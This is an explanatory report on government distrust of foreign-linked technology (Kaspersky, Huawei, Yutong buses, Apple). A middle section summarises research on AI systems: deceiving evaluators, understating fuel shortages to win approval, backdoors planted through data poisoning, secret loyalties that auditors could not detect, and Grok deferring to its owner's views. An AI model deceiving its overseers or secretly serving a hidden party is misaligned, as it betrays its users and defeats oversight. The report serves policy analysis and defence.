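# Suspicion of foreign-linked technology under great-power rivalry

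## How a product can work against its user

Rival states often restrict each other's technology for fear that a foreign government could turn it against its users. The United States and several of its allies have pushed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks, and the United States has banned the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. China has questioned the American chip designer Nvidia about whether its AI chips can report their location or be switched off from abroad. In 2026 the Pentagon showed a similar suspicion of a domestic supplier when it labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk.

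The fear in these cases is that a product can work against its user even while it functions properly. A mobile network could connect every call and also copy some of the calls to an intelligence service, and the callers would not be able to tell.

### What a buyer fears

The most familiar worry is spying, in which someone other than the owner gets a copy of the data a product handles. In its June 2024 case against Kaspersky, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited the broad access that antivirus software has to customers' information and the chance that employees could transfer that information to Russia. The same access can be used for sabotage, since a program allowed to install files on a computer can install harmful ones.

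Location tracking is a form of spying, but it merits separate mention because the location of some goods is itself secret. An army does not want to reveal where its vehicles are, and a buyer of restricted chips may not want the seller's government to know which data centre holds them. A related idea, location verification, is a technical check of whether a chip is in or near the place its owner claims.

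The last fear is losing the product altogether. Remote shutdown, which newspapers often call a "kill switch", means that someone other than the owner can disable the product from a distance. Withholding updates has a similar effect, but more slowly. An antivirus program that stops receiving descriptions of new viruses still runs, but it misses any that have appeared since.

Officials call most of this supply-chain risk, meaning the danger that a supplier, or someone with power over it, will sabotage, spy through or withdraw a product. The legal wording in *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard provision in US defence contracting, is a little narrower. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may subvert a system to spy through it or degrade it, so there has to be an enemy somewhere behind the product.

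Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the cameras had no internet connection, so the buses could not send pictures. The VDL could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong could, and its maker had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus.

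Yutong called this "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. The two accounts conflict on whether remote access reaches any system the bus needs to keep moving. Neither side describes an actual stoppage, and the Danish operator Movia told the Associated Press that the authorities in Denmark had not reported any case of a deactivated bus (*Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025).

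The same test helps to separate two terms that people often confuse. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a product, whether or not anyone intended it. Experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, and told the provider, which has since dealt with them. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a product. If Yutong's engineers had hidden a second, undisclosed SIM card behind a panel, that would have been a backdoor, but Ruter reported nothing of the kind. The update link was a maintenance feature that Yutong openly describes, rather than a vulnerability or a backdoor. If Ruter is right, it also made remote shutdown possible.

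Official glossaries make much the same distinction. NIST's glossary entry *backdoor*, from the US standards agency, emphasizes that the route is undocumented, while the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* cites a definition that emphasizes intent, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". Intent is hard to establish because a programmer can make a deliberate vulnerability look exactly like a careless mistake. An inspector who finds it will learn very little about why it is there.

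Ruter compared a new Chinese bus with an older Dutch one, so the difference between them may come from age as much as from origin. Movia reported that the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings called this "not a Chinese bus concern" but a problem for every vehicle with such electronics. Sustainable Bus notes that a new electric Mercedes also takes updates over the air. The capability is common, but vehicles differ in which company holds it and who can give that company orders.

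### Why a buyer can seldom rule it out

Failing to find a backdoor in a product does not prove that it has none, because a modern telephone exchange or security suite runs to millions of lines of code and a backdoor may need only a few of them.

An inspector cannot check an AI model's behaviour by reading it line by line. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, explains that developers write conventional software as explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a change to them. An AI model instead learns its behaviour from training data, so an attacker who slips poisoned examples into the data can alter the behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. The attacker may not need many examples. The report cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in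 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

An inspection covers only the version inspected, and the supplier may replace that version with an update the next week. Ruter responded by delaying incoming signals so that its staff can check each update before it reaches the bus. This is workable because the Yutong's systems are barely integrated and have a single connection to the outside world. Ruter expects later generations of bus to be harder to secure. Delaying updates is more harmful for other products. An antivirus program is less effective while its updates wait, and any device that goes without fixes stays open to publicly known vulnerabilities.

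The third obstacle is that even an honest supplier may have to obey its government. Kaspersky, for example, has to comply with Russian government requests for assistance or information. The US ban relied heavily on this point, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination*. Russia is on the American list of "foreign adversaries", along with China, Iran, North Korea and a few others. A buyer could read every line of a product's code and find it clean, but still not know what a government might later order the supplier to do.

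### Whom the tool serves

So far, the threat has come from a foreign government. A tool can also work against its user in other ways, and these call for different remedies. Suppose a defence ministry buys planning software that takes in maps, fuel stocks and the positions of army units, then drafts routes for supply convoys.

In one scenario, a foreign government orders a software maker headquartered in its country to secretly add a function to the next update. The software still plans excellent convoy routes, but it now copies every one to a server in that country.

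In another version, the tool obeys its maker against its user's wishes, and no foreign power is involved. A ministry wants to extend a domestic company's software to choosing targets without human approval, but the company has built it to refuse, and the software does so in the middle of an operation. Whether this is a scandal or a safeguard depends on one's view of the ministry. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon falls into this category. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it began when the company would not agree by contract to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded with a label that had previously gone only to companies from adversary nations, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*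 (2026) pointed out.

In the last version, the software is an AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Its developers trained it by rewarding plans that commanders approved. Commanders approved plans more readily when the fuel figures looked comfortable, so the system learned to understate shortages. No government, executive or engineer asked for this, so an investigator could trace the company's ownership and read all its correspondence without finding a culprit.

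This last problem, in which an AI system pursues goals that neither its makers nor its users intended, is called misalignment. The fuel example is invented, but researchers have seen the same mechanism in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, describes one in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. The developers wanted correct answers but rewarded answers that evaluators believed were correct. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

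Many writers use "misalignment" more loosely, for any conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. On that usage, the software that refuses an order would also be misaligned, at least from the ministry's point of view. The narrower sense separates a system that departs from its developer's intentions from one that follows them against its user's wishes, which a worried official could easily confuse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system that reliably does what its developers intend stays under control, though users may have less control over it. Perfect alignment in the narrower sense would therefore fix the fuel problem but would not change the ministry's position with respect to the software's maker.

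A hidden loyalty, which researchers usually call a "secret loyalty", is behaviour deliberately built into an AI model so that it secretly serves a particular person, company or state. Such a model has features of both an obedient tool and a misaligned one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts these loyalties along two scales. The first runs from a model that acts only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, to one that looks for openings in every conversation. The second runs from a single fixed action to whatever the model judges most useful to whoever it serves. A loyalty at the narrow end is an ordinary backdoor, while a model at the wide end acts without anyone having to prompt it.

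Narrow versions already exist in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose experiment the agenda summarises, trained small versions of the Chinese model Qwen to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Under realistic limits, auditors who could study only the models' answers failed to tell the altered models from unaltered ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

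A hidden loyalty does have a beneficiary, however, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this as an advantage for defenders. An inspector can list the governments, companies and people with a motive to corrupt a model and check whether it treats any of them specially. An inspector looking for misalignment has no such list to work from. Changing suppliers would also do little for the ministry with the wrong fuel figures if the next company trains its system in the same way.

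Real cases will not always fit a single category. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour had emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, the model leaned towards its maker's owner, as one with a built-in loyalty would, although nobody had designed it to.

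### Two claims

Rivalry may do some good here, because a state with an enemy has a reason to ask what its tools are really doing. A state that has learned to ask this about routers and chips might go on to ask it about AI, but it might also fail to do so.

One view is that rivalry makes states alert to tools that could serve someone else, meaning ready to look for signs that a tool works against its user and act on them. Evidence would support this view if states under pressure from a rival found real backdoors or vulnerabilities they had earlier overlooked, or if their restrictions followed what inspectors found. It would count against the view if states imposed restrictions before they had evidence and never found any, or if officials ignored the same capability in a friendly country's product. False alarms, where a state treats an uncompromised product as compromised, also count against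 it. A government that bans everything from a rival will ban any compromised products too, but this doesn't show that it can detect them. False alarms are hard to count because a clean inspection does not clear a product and many accusations remain unresolved.

The other claim is that this alertness extends to AI systems whose own goals may differ from their users'. Good evidence for it would be officials testing AI systems, including domestic ones, for goals that nobody gave them, and holding back a system because of the results. Rules based only on who owns the supplier would be evidence against it. There is some reason to doubt the claim at the outset. The contracting provision on supply-chain risk presupposes an adversary, and the case of the planning software with the wrong fuel figures doesn't involve one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a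 Washington think tank, judges that policymakers have begun to address the misuse of AI but are less aware of misalignment.

Some precautions taken against a foreign government work whatever the cause of the problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means monitoring a model as it works and blocking harmful actions, without first establishing whether anyone has tampered with it. A ministry that did this out of fear of a rival would also catch some misaligned behaviour. It would be better protected, though not yet alert in the way the second claim describes.

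### Timeline

- October 2012: The US House Intelligence Committee advises American companies against buying Huawei equipment.
- 2017: The US Department of Homeland Security bans Kaspersky products from federal networks.
- May 2019: An executive order lets the US Commerce Department block technology from "foreign adversary" suppliers.
- July 2020: Britain orders Huawei equipment out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027.
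- June 2024: The Commerce Department bans Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products from the US market.
- July 2025: China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.
- February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- August 2026: A federal judge rules one designation unlawful, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.
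- September 2026: An appeals court upholds the other; the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing in November.

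## Kaspersky: a ban based on who could command the maker

Antivirus software needs more access to a computer than almost anything else people install on it. It has to open every file to look for viruses and be able to delete files that belong to other programs, so it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and change nearly everything on the machine. It also stays in constant contact with its maker. The maker sends out new signatures, the descriptions the program uses to recognise viruses, and the program can send suspicious files back for analysts to study. Kaspersky collects these files through the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN).

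An antivirus company could therefore act against its customers without building a backdoor, by misusing functions they already know about. This makes Kaspersky a strong test of the fear of foreign technology, because few products would be more useful to an intelligence service and misuse would look much like normal operation.

### The files on a home computer

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen secret files from the home computer of a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the hackers seemed to have found the files through the computer's Kaspersky antivirus software. The New York Times then reported that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and seen Russian hackers using the company's software to search for the code names of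 American intelligence programmes. Neither newspaper established whether Kaspersky had helped the hackers or was another of their victims.

Kaspersky published its own account the following month. It said that in 2014 its software had detected hacking tools on a computer in the United States, and that they came from a group many experts associate with the NSA. The computer's owner had switched off the antivirus to run a pirated activation tool for Microsoft Office, which infected the machine with a backdoor. Once the antivirus was on again, it flagged an archive of suspicious files and uploaded it to Kaspersky. An analyst opened the archive, found source code for the hacking tools and four documents with classification markings, and told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company said that it had not shared the archive with anyone, and that the backdoor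 could have given others access to the computer.

In both versions, a Kaspersky product exposed American secrets stored on a private computer. The versions differ on whether the Russian state got the secrets, and no outsider can verify that Kaspersky kept no copy. If the company's account is right, the software did nothing improper when it found the American government's malware and sent it to Kaspersky, as antivirus software does.

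### From federal computers to the courts

In September 2017, before these stories appeared, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to find and remove Kaspersky-branded products on their systems. It cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, as well as the power of Russian agencies to demand the company's help. ExecutiveGov reports that DHS had to help six small agencies scan their systems after they missed the first deadline.

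Congress then wrote the ban into the defence act for the 2018 fiscal year. The statute went further than the directive, and its implementing rules also bar contractors from supplying agencies with Kaspersky hardware, software or services, according to *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal that November. Neither court decided whether the company's software had spied on anyone. The appeals judges regarded the statute as a precaution to protect the government's computers rather than a punishment, so Congress did not have to prove wrongdoing.

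In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. It reasoned that a Russian maker could carry out attacks itself, that its government could force it to, or that attackers could use it without its knowledge. The agency didn't claim to have found anything in the software, and Kaspersky called the decision political.

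Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne to stop the warning, and lost. German law lets the BSI warn the public about security gaps, and the court reasoned that any antivirus program could become one because of its far-reaching powers over a computer. The judges said the agency recommends such programs anyway only because it trusts the companies that make them. Although Kaspersky's software had not changed, the invasion had damaged that trust in the company.

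### The legal test

Earlier American measures covered the government's own purchases. To stop private sales, the Commerce Department used Executive Order 13873, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets the Department block transactions in information or communications technology that pose an "undue or unacceptable risk" and involve products designed, made or supplied by anyone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. In 2024 the list of adversaries included Russia, China and smaller states such as Cuba (International Trade Insights, 2024).

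The risk can be of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy. It can also be any other unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans, which gives officials broad discretion. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), they must consider how persistent the threat is, what kind of vulnerability is involved and whether a lesser measure would address it. They do not have to show that anyone has already misused the product.

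The case against Kaspersky took almost three years. The Justice Department referred it to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents from the company in May 2022, sent it provisional findings in October 2023, and received its written response in January 2024. The Secretary of Commerce signed the ban that June. Officials relied on Kaspersky's documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies. The evidence they list includes no secret American intelligence proving misuse, whether or not any existed.

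### The argument, premise by premise

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* starts with the company's legal position. Kaspersky sold to Americans through a Massachusetts corporation owned by a British company with its headquarters in Moscow. A Russian company owned the rights to the software, and much of the design work took place in Russia. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and majority owner, is a Russian citizen who lives in Russia. Russian law obliges companies to cooperate with the FSB, the country's main domestic security service. According to an expert report that DHS commissioned and the Commerce Department cites, this may include installing FSB equipment. The company did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with FSB requests.

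The next premise is that Kaspersky had access to its customers' data. Its engineers wrote code that ran in the kernel of American computers, and the Department said that they could change it to send data to servers in Russia. Officials also worried about KSN because what it collects depends on threat indicators, the patterns that mark a file as suspicious. Kaspersky keeps these secret and can change them every day. It could use an indicator to pick out documents on a chosen subject instead of a virus, and the customer would see only another routine upload.

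The Department also feared sabotage, through malicious software or withheld signatures. The company replied that it had safeguards against slipping malicious code into its products. The Department answered that Kaspersky would not need to do so, because its scanning gives it early knowledge of vulnerabilities in other companies' software and a list of the computers that run that software. It could pass both to Russian hackers, who would carry out the attack. This is the strongest point in the document, because no inspection of Kaspersky's code would reveal a tip-off.

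The last premise is that Russia is able and willing to do such things. The Department cites the 2020 American indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over destructive cyberattacks. These included NotPetya, which spread in 2017 after the attackers hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. The example supports the fear that Russia would use software updates to carry out attacks. But it weakens the argument from jurisdiction, because the program's maker was Ukrainian and the GRU gained access by breaking in.

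All of this concerns possible harm. The Department wrote that what matters is whether Russia could use Kaspersky's software "strategically to cause harm to the United States", and it set aside the question of whether the software works well. The published text doesn't cite any occasion on which the software spied on an American or damaged a computer, and it doesn't mention the NSA files.

A separate measure on the day of the announcement did allege past conduct. The Department put two Russian Kaspersky companies and one British one on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), they had cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities in support of the government's "cyber intelligence objectives". That is a far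 more serious charge than being subject to Russian law. A listing requires "specific and articulable facts", but the press release contains none about Kaspersky, so outsiders cannot judge whether the cooperation involved customers' computers or something like advice on defending Russian ministries. The Treasury also sanctioned 12 of the company's officers and directors, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Issues First Ever Ban on Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024), but not Eugene Kaspersky.

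Under the ban, Americans may still buy Kaspersky's reports on hacking groups, its training and some of its consulting, provided that these are purely informational. A report on hackers comes from the same Russian company as the antivirus software, but it doesn't give the company access to the customer's files. The ban therefore depends on access as well as nationality, which makes it more selective than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

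### What Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky had been trying to answer this argument since 2017, when it started its Global Transparency Initiative. It opened centres where governments and business customers could review its source code, and it moved the processing of suspicious files from many countries to Switzerland. In 2024 it also told the Department that staff in Russia could see only aggregate or statistical data that they could not tie to a person, as Fortune's *Kaspersky shutters US operations after government software ban* (2024) reports.

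The Department accepted that threat data from North American users sat on Swiss servers, but thought that this solved little while employees in Russia could still reach American customers' systems. Kaspersky's rules on data were internal policies, which its leaders could change whenever they liked. Nor was the data clearly anonymous. The licence agreement allowed the software to collect device identifiers and location information, and one service for finding a lost device could operate its camera. (Other companies' lost-phone services raise the same issue, though the Department had no reason to discuss them.)

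In its written reply Kaspersky also proposed new restrictions, including changes to how it staffed and ran its American business. The details are in a confidential appendix, so only the Department's verdict is public. The Department found that the staffing changes would leave the Russian parent's control intact, and that the technical measures did not address withheld malware signatures or misuse of kernel access. It also said that none of the proposed data safeguards was "completely effective", a standard few security measures could meet. But its objection about signatures and kernel access is hard to answer, because antivirus programs need frequent updates and deep access to work well.

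Kaspersky responded publicly that officials had relied on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" instead of thoroughly evaluating its products, according to THE Journal's *Feds Ban Kaspersky Sales, Citing 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024). This is a largely fair description of the decision but a weaker defence, because the Department was worried about future orders from the FSB.

The company soon gave up its American business. New sales had to end on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software but would get no new signatures, which was one of the harms the Department had feared from Russia. Shortly before the September deadline, Kaspersky removed its antivirus from many American computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product, in its place. It had announced the change by email, but some customers said it surprised them. Nothing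 suggests bad intent, but Kaspersky had remotely replaced a program with kernel access on all these computers, which is more or less the power officials had described.

### After Kaspersky

Other governments have continued to act against Kaspersky. Australia ordered its government bodies to remove the company's products in early 2025, as Sarraf reported in *Australia bans the use of Kaspersky products by government entities*. In the United States, the debate is now about companies with looser ties to Russia.

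Friedman (2023) explains in *Boyens* that the effort to remove Kaspersky from federal networks led to a permanent body for such cases, the Federal Acquisition Security Council. In September 2025, the Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under the law that created the council, excluding the backup and security company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' systems. DHS published a similar order for civilian agencies in October 2026. Like antivirus software, Acronis' tools have "privileged or root access", meaning nearly unlimited control of the customer's system. DHS gave this access as one of its reasons, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*.

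Acronis has its headquarters in Switzerland. It left Russia in early 2022, and a Swedish investment fund later bought it, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло. Власти США запретили софт Acronis на компьютерах* (2026). American officials had been examining the company for nearly ten years. A former DHS employee said they had wanted to know, among other things, whether its Russian staff still helped to develop the products, according to The Moscow Times' *США запретили госведомствам использовать софт Acronis* (2026). The question was sensible, because the FSB can reach an engineer in Moscow wherever the company is registered. But having staff in Russia is a weaker link than Kaspersky's, and treating it as a risk leaves a company that wants to cut its ties to Russia unsure of what would be enough.

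In November 2026 the Commerce Department used Executive Order 13873 to order RETN, a British company that carries internet traffic between continents, to remove its equipment from American networks by 1 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) concludes that RETN poses undue and unacceptable risks but gives no reasons. Mok (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Announces Restrictions on U.K.-based Telecom Backbone Provider RETN*, contrasts this with the explanation that the Department gave for Kaspersky. RETN calls the order against it baseless and says that earlier government reviews concerned its founders' place of birth. InternetUA's *Загроза нацбезпеці через зв’язки з РФ* (2026) reports that two Russian engineers founded the company, but also that its group includes an operator still active in Russia. Without published reasons, nobody outside the Department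 can tell which of these facts influenced the decision.

Rules based on ownership also give companies a reason to hide who owns them. In September 2026 American prosecutors charged two leaders of Oxygen Forensics, whose tools extract data from phones, with conspiracy to commit fraud. They allege that the company hid its Russian ownership to win millions of dollars in government contracts (Starks, 2026, *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership*). If the charge is true, the security agencies among its customers failed to detect that ownership.

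### Would the argument condemn every security product?

Critics object that the case against Kaspersky would apply to any security company in any country. If the company were American and the customer were a Russian ministry, most of the premises would still hold. American law can compel companies to hand over data and to keep quiet about it. American agencies can plainly spy through computers, since the files on the home computer were about NSA hacking tools. American security products also run in the kernel. On 19 July 2024, the day before the ban on new Kaspersky sales took effect, a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A deliberately harmful update could have done the same.

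One answer is that American companies can fight their government in court. In 2016 Apple resisted an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way to unlock it. A Russian company would have much less chance of defying the FSB. But a Russian ministry could not rely on this difference, because much American intelligence work is secret and the law gives foreigners abroad weaker protection.

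It is better to accept most of the objection. The argument counts against any product with deep access whose maker answers to the buyer's enemy, so the verdict depends on the buyer. Washington can reasonably avoid Kaspersky while Moscow reasonably avoids CrowdStrike. The Cologne court came close to saying this when it held that only trust in the maker separates a recommended antivirus program from a security gap.

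But we learn very little about the product from a ban on these grounds. The Commerce Department could have written nearly the same determination whether Kaspersky had never harmed a customer or worked for the FSB every day. The ban may well be prudent, but it doesn't show that the Department can tell these cases apart. A later section considers whether rivalry explains the ban's timing.

### Russia's accusation against Apple

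Russia made a similar charge against an American company on 1 June 2023. The FSB announced that it had uncovered an American spying operation on several thousand iPhones, including some belonging to foreign diplomats in Russia. It accused Apple of working closely with the NSA but published no technical evidence. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products and never would.

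On the same day, Kaspersky reported that someone had been spying on its staff through their iPhones. Its engineers had noticed odd traffic on the office Wi-Fi network. They could not inspect the phones directly because Apple restricts access to the system, so they made backups and reconstructed the attack from the traces. The attackers sent an invisible message with an attachment that took over the phone without the owner doing anything. The malware could then record through the microphone, copy stored passwords and track the phone's location. Kaspersky found it on several dozen employees' phones, with traces going back to 2019, and named the campaign Operation Triangulation.

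Unlike the FSB, Kaspersky published details that others could check. Apple fixed the flaws, and in December 2023 Kaspersky's researchers described the whole attack, which combined four vulnerabilities that Apple had not known about. The attackers got past a hardware protection for the phone's memory by using a feature of Apple's chips that no public document described and Apple's software did not appear to use. The researchers guessed that engineers had built the feature for testing or debugging, or had left it in by mistake. They could not explain how the attackers had learned of it.

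The secret feature is the best evidence for the FSB's charge, but it is weak. An undocumented way around a protection looks somewhat like a backdoor, but nothing shows that Apple meant it as one. Attackers with enough time and money might have discovered the feature by experimenting on the chips, or they might have stolen Apple's internal documents or recruited an employee. The evidence is also consistent with secret help from Apple, but does not make that more likely than the other explanations. Apple's repairs do not settle the matter, since it would have had to fix the flaws once they became known, whether or not it had helped the attackers.

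The evidence also did not identify the attackers. The expense and skill of the operation suggest a state, and a Russian security company would be an obvious target for American intelligence, but Kaspersky did not name a country. A Russian government centre for computer incidents said that the FSB and Kaspersky had described the same campaign. That would link the phones to one another, but it would not show that the NSA or Apple was involved.

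The newspaper Kommersant had already reported in March 2023 that the Kremlin had told some of its staff to give up their iPhones by the start of April. Anyone who did so because Apple is an American company would have been safe from this malware, even if Apple had no part in creating or spreading it.

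## Huawei: why inspecting the equipment did not settle the matter

American officials banned Kaspersky's software without relying on an inspection of it, whereas Britain inspected Huawei's products for ten years. Specialists at a laboratory in Oxfordshire, supervised by British intelligence, read the Chinese company's source code and tested its equipment, and they found hundreds of vulnerabilities. British and American officials then disagreed about what the findings meant.

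Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company makes most of what a mobile operator needs, including base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and core network computers, which identify callers and route their traffic. Someone with secret access to this equipment could copy calls, track a phone or cut off service to a whole region in a crisis. Huawei is also subject to Chinese law, so the argument from jurisdiction applies to it much as it did to Kaspersky.

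### The laboratory in Banbury

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose Huawei as a supplier for a major network upgrade in 2005. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the clearances and approved the list of products to examine.

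Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was more or less policing itself. The government responded by creating an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young also audited each year whether Huawei's head office was interfering. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the auditors found that three reports had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators in 2019, all on low-impact issues. The auditors had no major concerns, and nothing in the centre's blunt findings suggests that it was lenient towards Huawei, its owner.

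The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. When its staff found a vulnerability, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so Huawei could fix it.

### Reading the code is not enough

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are very hard for people to read, so the inspectors worked largely from source code that Huawei supplied. But Huawei's engineers in China had built the binaries used in British networks, so the inspectors could learn about those networks from the source code only if it matched the binaries.

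To check that an operator's binary was built from the source code under inspection, an inspector has to compile the complete code with the same compiler version and settings, then compare the result with the binary the operator received. The NCSC calls a match "binary equivalence". The two files need not be identical, since a compiler may stamp the date on its output, but the inspector should be able to explain every difference.

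For example, the centre's inspectors found code in a 4G base station that redefined a safe copying function as an unsafe one. Software constantly copies data within a computer's memory. A safe function first checks that the data will fit in the space set aside for it, while an unsafe one copies it regardless. When a programmer wrote the name of the safe function, the compiler would substitute the unsafe one and discard the size limit.

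Suppose a base station sets aside 8 bytes of memory for a message from a phone. The next 4 bytes hold a number that is 1 if the sender is an administrator and 0 if not. An attacker sends a 12-byte message whose last 4 bytes encode the number 1. The safe function compares 12 with 8 and does not copy the message. The unsafe function copies all 12 bytes, so the last 4 overwrite the 0 with a 1 and the base station treats the attacker as an administrator.

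Suppose also that a forgotten file on the build computer in China contains such a redefinition, but the source code sent to Banbury does not. The inspector reads every line and correctly reports that the source code is safe, but the base station runs the unsafe version. If the inspector rebuilds the program from that source code, the new binary will contain an instruction, comparing the message's length with 8, that is missing from the base station's binary. The inspector won't know whether someone left the file there by accident, but will have a reason to ask about the difference.

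Matching a binary to its source code only works if two untampered builds of the same code come out nearly alike, and Huawei's did not. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) described build computers that still held leftovers from earlier builds, and compilers that could produce different results from the same input. If two untampered builds differ in ten thousand places, nobody is likely to notice one missing size check. The inspectors had also lacked the full source code for years. Their first attempt to match a binary, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. The full code seems to have arrived only from 2017.

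For most of the centre's first decade, its staff could not show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. By early 2019 Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could use that version. The centre had verified eight builds by its next report. Huawei promised repeatable builds of everything it sold to British operators from December 2020, but the NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still producing them as a special project for Britain.

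Even a successful match does not rule out a backdoor. In a 1984 lecture Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a doctored compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, leaving no trace in their source code. An inspector who used such a compiler from the manufacturer would reproduce the backdoor and get a perfect match. The Board also pointed out that a match does not show whether the code is any good.

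### What the inspectors found

Every year the Board tells the government's national security adviser how confident it is that Britain can manage the risks of using Huawei. In July 2018 it lowered its assessment to "limited assurance", where it remained in 2019 and 2020. The Board thought Britain could manage the equipment it already had, largely because the inspectors had come to know its defects so well, but that new products would be harder to manage.

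When the inspectors examined a 4G base station in 2018, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. Whenever someone finds a flaw in the library, engineers have to fix each copy separately. Huawei cut the complete copies to six in its next major version, but the software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

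The inspectors also examined the program on one of the base station's public-facing circuit boards. It contained about 1,200 calls to unsafe memory-handling functions, which Huawei's own rules had forbidden since 2013, and more than 8,400 calls to safe ones. The inspectors counted calls in the finished binary, so redefinitions in the source code could not distort the counts. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

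In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, and in 2019 the number rose significantly. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some especially badly written components, rather than to a further decline in Huawei's work. It also found that the four British operators with Huawei 5G base stations were running five different versions of the software, and the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

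In 2019 the centre made an exception to its rule of telling Huawei everything immediately. It had found a vulnerability of national significance, and it withheld the full details so that Britain could protect itself first. The Board's report does not identify the flaw, but it was probably in the broadband equipment discussed elsewhere in the report, where badly written code handled messages from customers. Operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the equipment on time, but the repair added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection.

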